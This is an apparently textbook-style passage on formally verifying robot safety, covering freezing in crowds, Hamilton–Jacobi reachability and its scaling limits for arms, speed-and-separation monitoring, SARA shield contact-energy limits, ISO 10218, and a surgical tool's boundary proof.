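A cautious robot can stop in a crowd and never set off again. Even in its slow tier, the hospital cart needs 0.91 m of clearance from the nearest person. If people keep passing closer than that during visiting hours, the cart is never allowed to move. It remains passively safe but doesn't deliver the medicine. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) describes earlier work on this freezing problem, including Frozone, a method that steers robots towards more pedestrian-friendly movements.

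A robot can also get stuck without a crowd. Suppose a wide bed stands between the cart and its goal, and the controller always steers straight for the goal. The filter removes the part of each command that would drive the cart into the bed. The cart slides along the bed until the goal is directly opposite, where the filter removes the whole command and the cart stops. If somebody nudges the cart sideways, it slides back. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) examines such resting points, which the filter creates. To escape, the cart needs a planner that will take it away from the goal for a while.

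Rewarding a robot for continuing to move can make it dangerous. *TASC* (2026) trained simulated service robots with equal penalties for running out of time and for colliding. The robots rarely ran out of time, but with ten pedestrians the collision rate was 17.4%. Waiting did little to help them in the simulation because the pedestrians would walk into a stopped robot. *TASC* describes a temporary stop as the safer failure among real people.

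Better barriers can reduce the conflict. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a learned barrier in simulated crowds of 5, 10 and 15 pedestrians, with 100 scenarios per crowd size. The barrier succeeded more often than four planners it was compared with, especially in denser crowds, and its paths and travel times were about as long as theirs. However, the filter may relax its safety condition when it can't find a command that satisfies it, so the results are evidence of good performance and not a formal guarantee.

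### Proofs that a safe robot can make progress

Mitsch and colleagues give two proofs in response to the objection that a verified robot might never reach its destination. The first concerns reaching a goal region on a straight lane, and it assumes that the robot starts at rest, its engine and brakes work, and the lane has no obstacles.

An invariant can't prove progress, because it describes something that stays true. Mitsch and colleagues instead use a variant, a measure of the work left that must shrink in every round. At 0.3 m/s with five decisions a second, the hospital cart covers 6 cm per round. If the goal region is 3 m away, the number of rounds left starts at about 50 and falls by one each round until the cart arrives.

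The second proof concerns a robot whose straight path crosses that of a moving obstacle. It shows that the robot can get across without ever being at the crossing point at the same time as the obstacle. The robot may go first if it would clear the crossing even if the obstacle accelerated as hard as it could. Otherwise it can wait. The proof requires the obstacle to keep moving at some minimum speed. An obstacle that is 4 m from the crossing and never slower than 0.5 m/s passes within about 8 seconds, and the robot can then drive on. If the obstacle may stop, it can block the crossing forever, and no proof of progress is possible.

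Like the first theorem, this one shows only that the robot can succeed. For controllers that always make the right choices, Mitsch and colleagues also prove that the robot arrives within a set time.

A crowded corridor does not meet the conditions of either theorem, since people stop to talk and one person may step into the gap another has just left. Any proof of progress has to assume a limit on how much others obstruct the robot. It also has to rule out conflicting goals, such as two robots with the same parking spot as their goal, and define how long a detour can be and still count as progress. A hospital could meet the first requirement at a busy crossing by installing a traffic light, which would limit how long people can keep the cart waiting.

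## Why is proof so much harder for a robot arm than for a wheeled robot?

The stopping proof for the hospital cart needs only one speed and one distance. Suppose the hospital mounts a seven-joint arm on the cart to hand out medicine, and gives the arm three speed tiers too. The cart's proof would not cover the arm, even if the arm never touched anything and its motors followed every command exactly. Engineers would need a method that doesn't rely on a short formula for the stopping distance, and the standard method of this kind fails on arms with far fewer than seven joints.

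### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

That method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes the backward reachable sets described earlier. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation as a game between the controller, which tries to keep the robot out of danger, and the disturbance, which tries to push it in. For two aircraft, danger might mean being less than five miles apart, with the second aircraft as the disturbance. The disturbance can respond to the controller's latest command at every instant, so the result covers the worst case.

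The method gives each state a value, which is the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on if both players do their best. Suppose the cart drives towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its brakes can slow it at 1 m/s², but a slope may reduce that by up to 0.2 m/s², so it needs up to 2.5 m to stop. The value is 0.5 m if the wall is 3 m away and −0.3 m if it is 2.2 m away. A negative value means the cart may crash even if it brakes fully. Without the slope, the value is *d* − *v*²/2*b*, the same formula as the barrier function in the previous section.

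For most robots, a computer has to find the values on a grid of states. Let ℓ(*x*) be the margin in state *x*, and let *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) be the state that follows command *u* and disturbance *w*. With no time left, the value *V*₀(*x*) is ℓ(*x*). With *k* steps left, it is

*V*ₖ(*x*) = min{ℓ(*x*), max over *u* of min over *w* of *V*ₖ₋₁(*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*))}.

For each grid point, the program tries every command, finds the worst disturbance for it and looks up the value of the resulting state. It then stores either the best of these values or the current margin, whichever is smaller. This is the same method as in the zone game, with numbers in place of "safe" and "lost". In continuous time, the formula becomes a partial differential equation. The result identifies all the safe states, to within the accuracy of the grid, and the best escape command for each.

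### How the grid grows

A wheeled robot has three variables, two for position and one for heading. A seven-joint arm has 14, because each joint has an angle and a speed. The table shows the size of the grid with 100 values per variable, and the time a computer would need to go through it once at a billion points per second. The full calculation goes through the grid once for every time step.

| Robot | Variables | Grid points | Time for one pass |
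|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 10^6 | 0.001 seconds |
| Car with varying speed | 4 | 10^8 | 0.1 seconds |
| Any robot with six variables | 6 | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| Six-joint arm | 12 | 10^24 | 32 million years |
| Seven-joint arm | 14 | 10^28 | 317 billion years |

A coarser grid doesn't solve the problem. With ten values per variable, the seven-joint arm needs 10^14 points, which would fit into about 400 terabytes. But if a shoulder joint turns through 340 degrees, neighbouring grid values are almost 38 degrees apart. A gripper 80 cm from the shoulder moves about half a metre between them.

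*Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) described problems with about five variables as intractable. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) put the usual limit at fewer than six. Even a computer 100 times as fast can handle only one more variable.

Shortening the list of commands doesn't help much either, since the grid has a point for every state. For robots that switch between a few modes of motion, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calculates that the computation grows with the square of the number of modes but exponentially with the number of variables. If each speed tier is a mode, going from three tiers to six multiplies the computation by four, while adding one variable multiplies it by 100.

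Chen and Tomlin show how to solve some large problems by combining exact solutions for their independent parts. For example, two carts with two variables each need two grids of 10^4 points instead of one grid of 10^8. An arm's joints aren't independent, because whether the elbow hits a shelf depends on the angle of the shoulder, and swinging one joint pushes on the others.

In *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025) applied the same planner to a simulated car and arm. It plans a fraction of a second ahead, and each plan must end in a state with a safe value. For the car, which has four variables, they computed the values on a grid of 50 × 50 × 50 × 30 points, or 3.75 million. The car succeeded in 99% to 100% of runs, depending on how far ahead it planned, compared with 80% to 98% without the values.

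The arm had to move as if carrying a cup of coffee past an obstacle without spilling it. Its six moving joints gave it 12 variables. With 50 points per variable, the grid would have had about 2.4 × 10^20 points in total, so Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the values instead. The arm succeeded in 11 of 15 runs with the network and 3 of 15 without it. Their proof that the planner can always find another safe plan assumes that the values are correct, and they acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee when a network estimates them.

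### What the neural approximations give up

Many of these networks build on DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021. The network takes a state and a time and outputs a value. Training adjusts the network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation as closely as possible at randomly chosen points, so the method needs no grid.

The equation never holds exactly everywhere. If the learned value is too low, the robot may be overcautious and treat a safe state as unsafe. If the value is too high, the robot may treat an unsafe state as safe. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that DeepReach's training penalises both errors equally. They train their own network towards values that are slightly too low. They prove that the exact solution to this altered problem is never above the true value and never more than ετ below it, where ε is a margin the engineers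 choose and τ is the time covered. With a margin of 5 cm per second and a period of one second, the exact solution would be at most 5 cm too low.

The network still only approximates that solution, so this proof doesn't cover the network. Givens and colleagues prove that engineers could make up for the difference by requiring an extra margin based on the largest error at any state and time. But engineers can only estimate that error, because they can test only a finite number of points. The largest system tested was a drone with 13 variables, where the new method labelled fewer unsafe states as safe than its competitors did.

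*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports results on problems with up to 80 variables. The largest is a network with one uncontrollable sender and 79 controllable receivers. This problem splits into simple parts, which made it possible to compare the computed answer with the true one, but a robot arm doesn't split up this way.

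They also tested two simulated cars that had to pass each other in a narrow gap, a problem with ten variables. Under their statistical certificate, at most 1% of the certified states lead to failure, with a one-in-ten-billion chance that this bound is wrong. The certificate covered the whole range of typical starting states, in which the cars face their goals from opposite ends at low speed. In simulation, 286 of 100,000 runs from that range failed. That rate of about 0.3% is within the 1% limit, but the hospital cart's proof permits no failures. Feng and Sahin's team leave dexterous handling of objects to future work, partly because their method considers only the strongest possible commands in each direction.

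Even measuring a network's error is hard for real arms. *NeHMO* (Chen, Kingston and Qureshi, 2026) trained a network to stop six-joint arms from hitting each other, with one arm as the controller and the other as the adversary. The paper compared the network's values with a grid solution for two aircraft and for a two-link arm that moves in a plane, but not for the six-joint arms, because no solver can produce the correct values for them.

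The values also depend on where the obstacles are, and on a kitchen counter that changes whenever somebody puts down a cup. Jang and Xiao (2026) note in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that it is impractical for a robot to solve the whole problem again each time an obstacle moves. A single network can learn many arrangements of obstacles, but it may label unsafe states as safe in arrangements that were rare in training.

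### Links that sweep through space

Unlike a wheeled robot, an arm changes shape as it moves, and any part of it can hit something. The elbow may swing into a monitor while the gripper moves away from it. The position of each link depends on the sines and cosines of all the joint angles before it, so equal steps in the angles don't produce equal steps in space. If the gripper is 80 cm from the shoulder, a one-degree error at the shoulder moves it by 1.4 cm.

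For example, an arm that moves in a flat plane might have two 40 cm links. Its upper arm points 60 degrees to the left of straight ahead, and its elbow bends 120 degrees back to the right, which puts the gripper 40 cm straight ahead of the shoulder. The shoulder then turns to 30 degrees while the elbow's bend decreases to 60 degrees. If both joints turn at constant speeds and start and finish together, the gripper moves straight forward to 69 cm.

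Suppose a program tries to enclose this movement but records only the range of each joint, 30 to 60 degrees for the shoulder and 60 to 120 degrees for the elbow. These ranges don't record that the joints move together, so the program has to allow for combinations that never occur in the movement. A shoulder at 60 degrees with an elbow at 60 would put the gripper 35 cm to the left of the line, and a shoulder at 30 degrees with an elbow at 120 would put it 20 cm to the right. If a bed rail runs parallel to the line, 12 cm to its right, the program rejects the movement, although no part of the arm would come near the rail.

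Dividing the movement into ten short intervals reduces the error to less than 4 cm on either side. This works when the program has the whole movement in advance. If a network outputs a new command several times a second, the program has to allow for every command the network might output, and the error builds up from one command to the next.

A robot arm also requires more comparisons. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that checks one planned movement at a time, comparing every link of the arm with every part of a person's body in every short time interval. Seven links and 14 body parts require 98 comparisons per interval, whereas the cart requires only one distance check.

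### Slowing one joint can cause a collision

The cart's proof relies on a slower speed always being at least as safe as a faster one. An arm's commands can't be ranked this way because each is a list of joint speeds, and one command may be slower than another for the shoulder but faster for the wrist.

Slowing one joint while leaving the others unchanged can make a command more dangerous. Suppose a safety limit halves the elbow's speed in the flat arm but not the shoulder's. When the shoulder reaches 30 degrees, the elbow has opened only to 90 degrees. The gripper would then be almost 15 cm to the right of the line, so it hits the bed rail on the way there. With the elbow at full speed, the gripper would have missed the rail by 12 cm.

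Slowing all the joints by the same factor avoids this, because the arm then follows the same path more slowly. Commands do have an order along a single fixed path, and the safety methods in the next section rely on that order. But a network that chooses each joint's speed separately can change the path at every step.

Some controllers command torques instead of speeds, as in the arm simulated by Wang and colleagues, and for these a smaller command isn't even gentler. Holding a 2 kg tray 80 cm from the shoulder takes about 16 newton-metres, plus the torque that supports the arm itself. If the controller commands much less, the tray falls. A command of zero therefore doesn't stop the arm, whereas the cart can stay where it is with its motors off.

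Without a ranking, a proof needs another way to cover the combinations of joint speeds. If each of seven joints can move at one of four speeds, there are 4^7 = 16,384 possible commands at each decision, and proving that one is safe may not help determine whether another is.

### Problems that no program can always solve

Faster computers would not remove every obstacle. Thumm and colleagues note that no method can compute exact reachable sets in general. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* adds that its algorithm may never finish for some systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches.

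These results also apply to many wheeled robots. The cart avoids the difficulty because its invariant is a one-line formula, so nobody has to compute its reachable set. An arm among cluttered shelves has no comparably simple invariant.

For synthesis, it matters whether the number of possible values is finite. The problem that Rodríguez and Sánchez solved is decidable because it fits into 37 bits. But the worst-case time for such problems grows doubly exponentially, like 2^(2^*n*), which is about 4 billion steps for *n* = 5 and 18 billion billion for *n* = 6.

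When variables can take infinitely many values, some problems still reduce to finite ones, but no procedure works for every problem. If the rules can store exact numbers and use them in the next step, they can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt. Engineers can round an arm's joint angles and speeds to a finite set of values, which guarantees an answer in principle, but allowing 100 values for each of the 14 variables gives 10^28 states.

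If a neural network controls the arm, someone also has to verify the network. Corsi and colleagues note that this problem is NP-complete. This means a program can quickly check a proposed violation, but every known method for finding violations or ruling them out can take exponentially long in the worst case. The network they verified for indoor driving has about 1,900 parameters, while PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside one current robot controller, has about three billion.

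### Four speed settings for an arm

*TempoVLA* (Jing, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a few speed settings can help an arm without any proof. They trained a vision-language-action model, built on PaliGemma, to work at an adjustable speed. In their real-world tests, a seven-joint arm carried out four kinds of pick-and-place task and one task with a soft object. About every two seconds, the language model GPT-4o used two camera images to set the speed to 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5 times normal.

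The arm succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts (96%) when GPT-4o chose the speed and in 44 (88%) at a fixed normal speed. A model trained without adjustable speeds succeeded in 40 (80%). Each setup had ten attempts at each of five tasks, so the advantage of letting GPT-4o choose could easily be luck.

GPT-4o chooses from only four settings, as it does for the hospital cart, but the arm itself can move in far more ways. The setting is only a phrase in the written instructions for a second model, which then picks a speed for each of the arm's seven joints and a command for the gripper. This second model has learned to make larger or smaller movements depending on the setting, but it still determines where the arm moves. If the arm is about to hit a drip stand at normal speed, it will also hit it at 0.75 times that speed, but will take a third longer to reach it.

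Nothing enforces the arm's speed-up setting either. On the real arm, a setting of 1.25 produced an average speed-up of 1.29, and the arm may have moved much faster than that at times. The cart's proof requires that the cart never exceed its tier's limit.

Jing and colleagues also tested more extreme speeds in simulation. The success rate was 96.6% at both 1 and 1.5 times the normal speed, but it fell to 75.8% at a quarter of the normal speed and 34.3% at four times the normal speed. At the lowest speed, the gripper often hovered around an object with movements too small to complete a grasp, and at high speeds it overshot. The success rates measure only completed tasks, so they don't show which speed causes the fewest collisions.

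After one step, the movement of the simulated arm's gripper differed from the requested movement by 3.8 cm at normal speed and by 14.6 cm at four times that speed. A proof would have to add these errors to its enclosing sets.

The list of settings also has no stop option, so GPT-4o has no safe fallback. Its instructions are to prefer the faster option when in doubt, whereas the cart brakes unless it has passed a test. In practice, GPT-4o mostly chose 1 or 1.25, which were more cautious settings than its instructions called for.

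Engineers could turn the settings into real speed tiers by adding a stop and having the arm's low-level controller enforce a limit on each joint. They could then prove how fast the arm can move, but to prove that it misses the drip stand, they would still have to check where each movement goes.

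## What can still be guaranteed for a robot arm near people?

Engineers prove a robot arm safe one short movement at a time, because nobody can compute every safe state of a seven-joint arm. A program can, however, work out where the arm will go in the next fraction of a second. Before each movement, a checker examines both the movement and a braking manoeuvre that would bring the arm to rest afterwards. The arm makes the movement only if both pass.

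### The next movement and the stop after it

Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, describe this loop for a six-joint arm that follows a planned path. Each round takes a few milliseconds. While the arm carries out one step, the program prepares the next:

1. It takes the next step along the path and adds a braking manoeuvre that begins where the step ends. The arm brakes along its path, so braking changes when it reaches each point but not where it goes.
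2. It computes all the space the arm could occupy until it has stopped.
3. It computes all the space that people nearby could occupy by then, given their measured positions and a maximum speed.
4. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm takes the next step. If they overlap, or a sensor fails, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed in the previous round.
5. While the arm brakes, the program keeps looking for a safe way to speed up again.

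The proof is by induction, as it was for the hospital cart. The invariant is that the arm is either at rest or has a checked way to stop. If the next plan passes the check, the arm switches to it and has a new way to stop; otherwise, it stays on the old plan and brakes. New sensor readings can't invalidate the old check, because it already allowed for everything a person could do before the arm came to rest.

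For example, the hospital arm's gripper might be moving straight towards a nurse's hand. The gripper can brake at 4 m/s², the system reacts in 16 milliseconds, and the hand moves at 2.0 m/s at most. The cart's stopping formula then requires a gap of 26 cm if the gripper is moving at 0.4 m/s and 14 cm if it is moving at 0.2 m/s. If the hand is 20 cm away, the program rejects the faster plan and accepts the slower one. Pereira and colleagues observed that their arm slowed down smoothly in such situations, as the checks alternately passed and failed.

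The method needs no grid of states because it follows a single path for a short time. To enclose a link's movement, the program draws a straight line between the starting and final positions of each end of the link, then adds a margin for the curve of the actual path. If an end accelerates at no more than α for *T* seconds, it is always within α*T*²/8 of the line. With α = 5 m/s², that margin is 2.5 cm for a 0.2-second plan and 63 cm for a one-second plan, so short plans enclose the movement much more tightly.

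A similar loop can choose the movement as well as check it. In ARMOUR, which Jonathan Michaux, Patrick Holmes and colleagues published in 2023, each joint's next movement follows a fixed formula with one adjustable number, so a seven-joint arm has seven numbers to choose. The program computes how these numbers affect the space the arm sweeps through, then searches for values that avoid all obstacles and stay within the motors' torque limits. Every candidate movement ends in a stop, so the arm can brake if the search finds nothing in time. ARMOUR allows for uncertainty about the weight of the arm and its load, but it assumes that obstacles stay still, so its guarantee doesn't cover people moving near the arm.

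### Stopping before a person arrives

In standards for industrial robots, "speed and separation monitoring" means slowing or stopping a robot according to its distance from people. In its strict form, the arm always stops before anyone can touch it, which gives it passive safety.

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) used it to shield a learned controller. About five times a second, a neural network chooses new target angles for the six joints of a simulated arm. The shield checks the resulting movement about 250 times a second. If it could intervene only when the network made a new choice, it would have to allow for a person moving 40 cm in the meantime, instead of less than 1 cm between its own checks. The arm normally accelerates gently, but the braking manoeuvre may use the manufacturer's full limits, which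 shortens the stop.

As with other shields, the proof holds whatever action the network outputs. But it assumes that nobody's joints move faster than 2 m/s, that the system measures people's positions to within a known error, and that the arm follows its planned movement exactly. Later versions of the method replace the last assumption with a limit on how far the arm may deviate from that plan.

Many factories use a simpler rule and stop the arm whenever somebody enters a fixed zone around it. Pereira and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their arm needed up to 174 milliseconds to stop, and measuring and computing took another 12 milliseconds. A person moving at 2.0 m/s covers 37 cm in those 186 milliseconds, so the fixed zone extended 37 cm beyond the arm's working area.

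The study's 28 volunteers were aged 22 to 30 and had little or no experience of robots. Each fetched jigsaw pieces one at a time from beside the moving arm and completed the puzzle 12 times over three days. Fifteen worked with the continuous check and 13 with the fixed zone. The arm lost a median of 36.2 seconds per puzzle with the continuous check, 36% less than the 56.6 seconds it lost with the fixed zone. The volunteers were not significantly faster with either.

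They also felt safer with the fixed zone by the end, although there had been no significant difference after the first puzzle. Pereira and colleagues suggest that this was because the arm stopped earlier and further away. Six of the 15 people who worked with the continuous check said they needed more time to get used to the robot, compared with one of the 13 in the other group. One volunteer wrongly believed that the arm sped up after a delay to make up for lost time. Factory workers might react differently, especially to a larger arm. The arm in this study moved its tool at no more than 0.43 m/s, and the task gave it no opportunity to trap anyone.

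A person who moves faster than the assumed maximum can reach the arm before it stops. In *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, Beckert, Pereira and Althoff first allowed for much faster human movements, but the arm then stopped so readily that people had to stay two to three metres away for it to work. Their final version checks two conditions. If people move at up to 1.6 m/s, the arm must stop before contact. If they move faster, the arm may still be moving when they touch it, but no point on it may exceed a set speed, which was 0.25 m/s in one test and 0.1 m/s in another.

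### How much energy a touch may carry

A robot arm that hands someone a cup has to come close to them, and it often couldn't finish if it had to stop before every possible contact. "Power and force limiting" allows the arm to touch people while moving, as long as the contact stays below a limit for pain or injury.

One way to set the limit is by kinetic energy, ½*mv*², where *m* is the effective mass a person would feel at the point of contact. This mass depends on the arm's posture and is usually less than the arm's total mass. Because energy grows with the square of speed, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg has 0.31 J at 0.25 m/s and 5 J at 1 m/s.

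Thumm and colleagues built SARA shield, a safety system based on such limits. It runs the same loop of movement and braking, but it can accept a plan even if the arm might touch someone, as long as the arm's energy at contact would be low enough. The table shows some of their limits and the highest speed each allows for an effective mass of 10 kg.

| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed at 10 kg |
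|---|---|---|
| Blunt part against the chest | 1.6 J | 0.57 m/s |
| Blunt part against a hand | 0.49 J | 0.31 m/s |
| Blunt part against the face | 0.11 J | 0.15 m/s |
| Sharp edge against a hand that can move away | 0.375 J | 0.27 m/s |
| Sharp edge against a trapped hand | 0.02 J | 0.06 m/s |

The limits for blunt parts come from a draft of the industrial standard and mostly reflect when people start to feel pain. The limits for sharp parts come mainly from experiments on skin damage and rest on the assumption that human skin behaves like an animal's dew claw. This difference leads to odd results, such as allowing a wedge-shaped tool to hit a free hand with 2.0 J, four times the limit for a blunt one.

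### Trapped or free to move

A hand that can move away absorbs much less of the arm's energy than a trapped one. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg at 1 m/s. If the hand is free, the arm pushes it along until both move at about 0.94 m/s, and only 0.28 J of the arm's 5 J goes into squeezing the hand. If the hand is trapped against a table, it may have to absorb the full 5 J, and the arm can keep pressing on it afterwards.

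Thumm and colleagues say in their introduction that people can safely withstand forces up to 20 times higher when they are free to move. Later they write that serious skin injuries occurred in the experiments at impact *speeds* 5 to 20 times higher. These claims are very different, since 20 times the speed means 400 times the energy. The limits in SARA shield are much stricter than the upper end of that range would allow. The largest difference, for a wedge against a hand, is a factor of 40 in energy, or about six in speed.

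SARA shield assumes that the arm could trap a person unless it can rule this out. For a fixed object such as a table, any one of three conditions is enough:

- The body part can't reach the table during the time being checked.
- The gap between the arm and the table stays wider than the body part.
- Every point on that section of the arm is moving away from the table's surface.

The third condition has to cover every point because an arm can turn as it moves, so the end nearest the table may be rising while the other end swings down onto somebody's hand. The program makes similar checks for gaps between two sections of the arm, such as the inside of the elbow. If two body parts might be touching, as when one hand rests on the other, it treats them as a single part with their combined thickness and the lower of their two limits.

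Next, the program calculates the energy behind each possible contact. It counts only the joints between the arm's base and the point of contact, so a spinning wrist adds nothing to the energy of a knock from the elbow. The program compares the energy with the limit at the start and end of each short interval. A strict proof would also have to show that the energy stays within the limit between those two moments.

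### How SARA shield performed

To measure how much the arm could still do, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, including stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling parts of a robot. Each task lasted three minutes, and the arm stood still throughout. They then simulated how far the arm would have got through its planned movements under different safety rules, compared with having no safety rules. The last column shows which rules they consider provably safe under their assumptions.

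| Safety rule | Completed with a blunt tool | Completed with sharp tools | Provably safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% | No |
| Stop as late as possible before contact | 59.2% | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming people stand still | 83.4% | 80.4% | No |
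| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% | Yes |

Allowing gentle contact and distinguishing trapped from free contact each made a large difference. The blunt tool's figure rose from 82.3% to 92.6% with the second change, which is puzzling because the listed limits for blunt tools are the same for both types of contact. Thumm and colleagues don't explain the increase.

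The people in the recordings couldn't react to the arm because it wasn't moving. In a further test, a real, moving six-joint arm completed 93.7% of its planned movement with SARA shield and 55.9% when it had to stop before any contact, which was close to the simulated results.

Two other experiments measured the contacts themselves. For trapped contact, the arm pressed tools of four shapes against a device that imitates the stiffness of five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded the force limit. For free contact, the arm hit a pendulum 145 times, with the energy limit set between 0.1 and 0.7 J. The energy the pendulum received, measured by the height of its swing, was always below the limit. This doesn't measure how much energy the arm kept, but injury depends on the energy that reaches the other body.

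The guarantee requires the system to measure people's positions with limited error and delay, which the experiments achieved with motion-tracking cameras, and people to approach the arm no faster than 1.6 m/s. The system also needs data on every fixed object that the arm could trap someone against, which is realistic in a factory but much less so on a cluttered hospital ward. SARA shield limits the force only during the initial impact, roughly the first half second. A separate safeguard, such as a force sensor that stops the arm, is needed to prevent it from pressing on someone for longer.

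The guarantee also assumes that people don't move into a painful contact. SARA shield counts only the arm's energy, but a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg moving at 1.6 m/s carries 0.77 J, which exceeds the hand's limit of 0.49 J even if the arm is standing still. As with passive safety, the guarantee covers only harm from the robot's movement.

### The 0.25 m/s limit in ISO 10218

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has long included a reduced speed of 0.25 m/s. According to Beckert and colleagues, the 2011 edition justified this speed by the time it gives people to move away or stop the robot, so the figure was not originally an injury limit.

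Thumm and colleagues criticise the 2024 draft of Part 2, which covers complete robot installations, for treating any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. They object that heavy robots exceed the force limits at this speed and that the rule works only for blunt shapes. A blunt part moving at 0.25 m/s reaches their energy limit for a hand at an effective mass of 15.7 kg and their limit for the face at 3.5 kg. At the same speed, a sharp edge against a trapped hand reaches its limit at 0.64 kg.

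The final version appeared in early 2025. It requires a reduced-speed function, and engineers must choose a speed for each application, up to a maximum of 0.25 m/s, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, has a separate clause on assessing the risk of contact between people and moving parts. The standard now also includes the force and pressure limits previously published separately in ISO/TS 15066, according to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*. Keeping below 0.25 m/s is therefore not enough to show that contact is harmless, and the criticism of the draft still applies to anyone who treats that speed as a safe limit for every robot.

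The new edition also divides robots into two classes. According to a summary by Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, a robot belongs to the lower-risk Class I if its mass is at most 10 kg, its force at most 50 N and its speed at most 0.25 m/s. At the upper limits of mass and speed, its kinetic energy would be 0.31 J, which is acceptable for blunt contact with a hand but almost three times the limit for the face. The class depends on the robot's design, not its use, so a Class I robot remains in Class I even when it holds a scalpel.

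The standard would not cover the hospital arm. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which covers the robot itself, excludes medical and healthcare robots, household products, and service robots in places open to the public. The hospital's engineers could still use the same contact limits, but they would have to justify them for patients, who may be frailer than factory workers.

### A surgical tool that stays inside its boundaries

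Surgery allows a different kind of guarantee, because surgeons can define in advance where a tool may go. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) studied a robot that holds the tool together with the surgeon during operations at the base of the skull. The robot measures how hard the surgeon pushes and moves the tool at a corresponding speed. Before the operation, the surgeon sets flat boundaries around the permitted region, and the robot must keep the tip of the tool inside them.

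In the original design, the robot slowed the tool near each boundary by removing part of its motion towards that boundary. The proof attempt uncovered two faults. One was that the robot could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react. A tool moving at 100 mm/s covers 1.8 mm in that time, so it could cross a slow zone 1 mm wide before the robot reacted. Kouskoulas and colleagues corrected this by making the robot predict where the tool would be at the next decision.

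The other fault appeared where two boundaries met at a sharp angle. In a narrow corner, moving away from one wall means moving towards the other, so when the robot corrected the tool's motion for one boundary, it could push the tool through the other. The designers had noticed that their calculation behaved irregularly at sharp angles but didn't know whether this mattered in practice. The theorem prover found a counterexample showing that it did.

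The new design multiplies the tool's whole motion by a factor between zero and one. This shortens the motion without changing its direction, so a correction for one boundary can never drive the tool through another. If necessary, the factor falls to zero and the tool stops. The robot slows the tool only when it is moving toward a boundary, so the surgeon can still pull it away freely.

Kouskoulas and colleagues proved that the new design keeps the tip of the tool inside any number of flat boundaries at any angles. The proof has 156,024 steps and 140 cases, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it. It holds however the surgeon pushes, as long as the force changes at a steady rate between decisions. It does not cover the rest of the tool or show that the surgeon put the boundaries in the right place.

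The surgeon's possible movements, like a learned controller's, can't all be listed, but the proof requires only the tip's distance from each boundary and how that distance will change. The other proofs for arms also leave the choice of movements open and bound something simpler: the arm's speed when a person could reach it, the energy of a contact, or the region the tool may enter.

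## Which dangers does a proof about motion leave out?

A proof rules out only violations of its safety property *G*. For an arm, *G* usually limits positions, speeds or the energy of a contact. The hospital arm could always stay within these limits and still drop a tray, pour boiling water over a hand or leave a glass where somebody will knock it off the table. The proof would still be correct, because *G* doesn't restrict what happens to the tray, the water or the glass.

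### An arm that has to touch things

The hospital cart must never be moving when it touches anyone. A robot arm can't follow the same rule for objects, since it has to move while touching a cup to pick it up. The arm's rule needs exceptions for the objects it is supposed to handle, and the proof then requires predicting how those objects will behave.

Even a simple grip is hard to prove safe. Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of a full paper cup, each with force *N*. Friction holds the cup if 2μ*N* ≥ *mg*, where *mg* is the cup's weight and the friction coefficient μ is lower for slippery surfaces. A 0.3 kg cup weighs 2.9 newtons, so each finger has to press with at least 2.5 newtons if the cup is dry (μ = 0.6) and 7.4 newtons if it is wet (μ = 0.2). If the cup collapses at 5 newtons, no single grip force can safely hold it both dry and wet.

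Engineers dealt with uncertainty about the cart's brakes by assuming the weakest braking power, which is safe because leaving too much room never causes a collision. A grip can be too weak or too strong, so using enough force to hold the most slippery cup would crush it. Sensors in the fingers could detect slipping and adjust the force, but the proof would then have to cover how fast the sensors react and how the cup bends.

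A small error in μ can also change whether a pushed cup slides or tips over. If the arm slowly pushes a cup at height *h*, and the cup's base has radius *r*, the cup slides when μ is less than *r*/*h* and tips over when μ is greater. For a 3 cm radius and a push 10 cm above the table, this threshold is 0.3. If engineers know only that μ is between 0.2 and 0.4, the reachable set has to include both an upright cup and a spilled one, even if the arm pushes more slowly.

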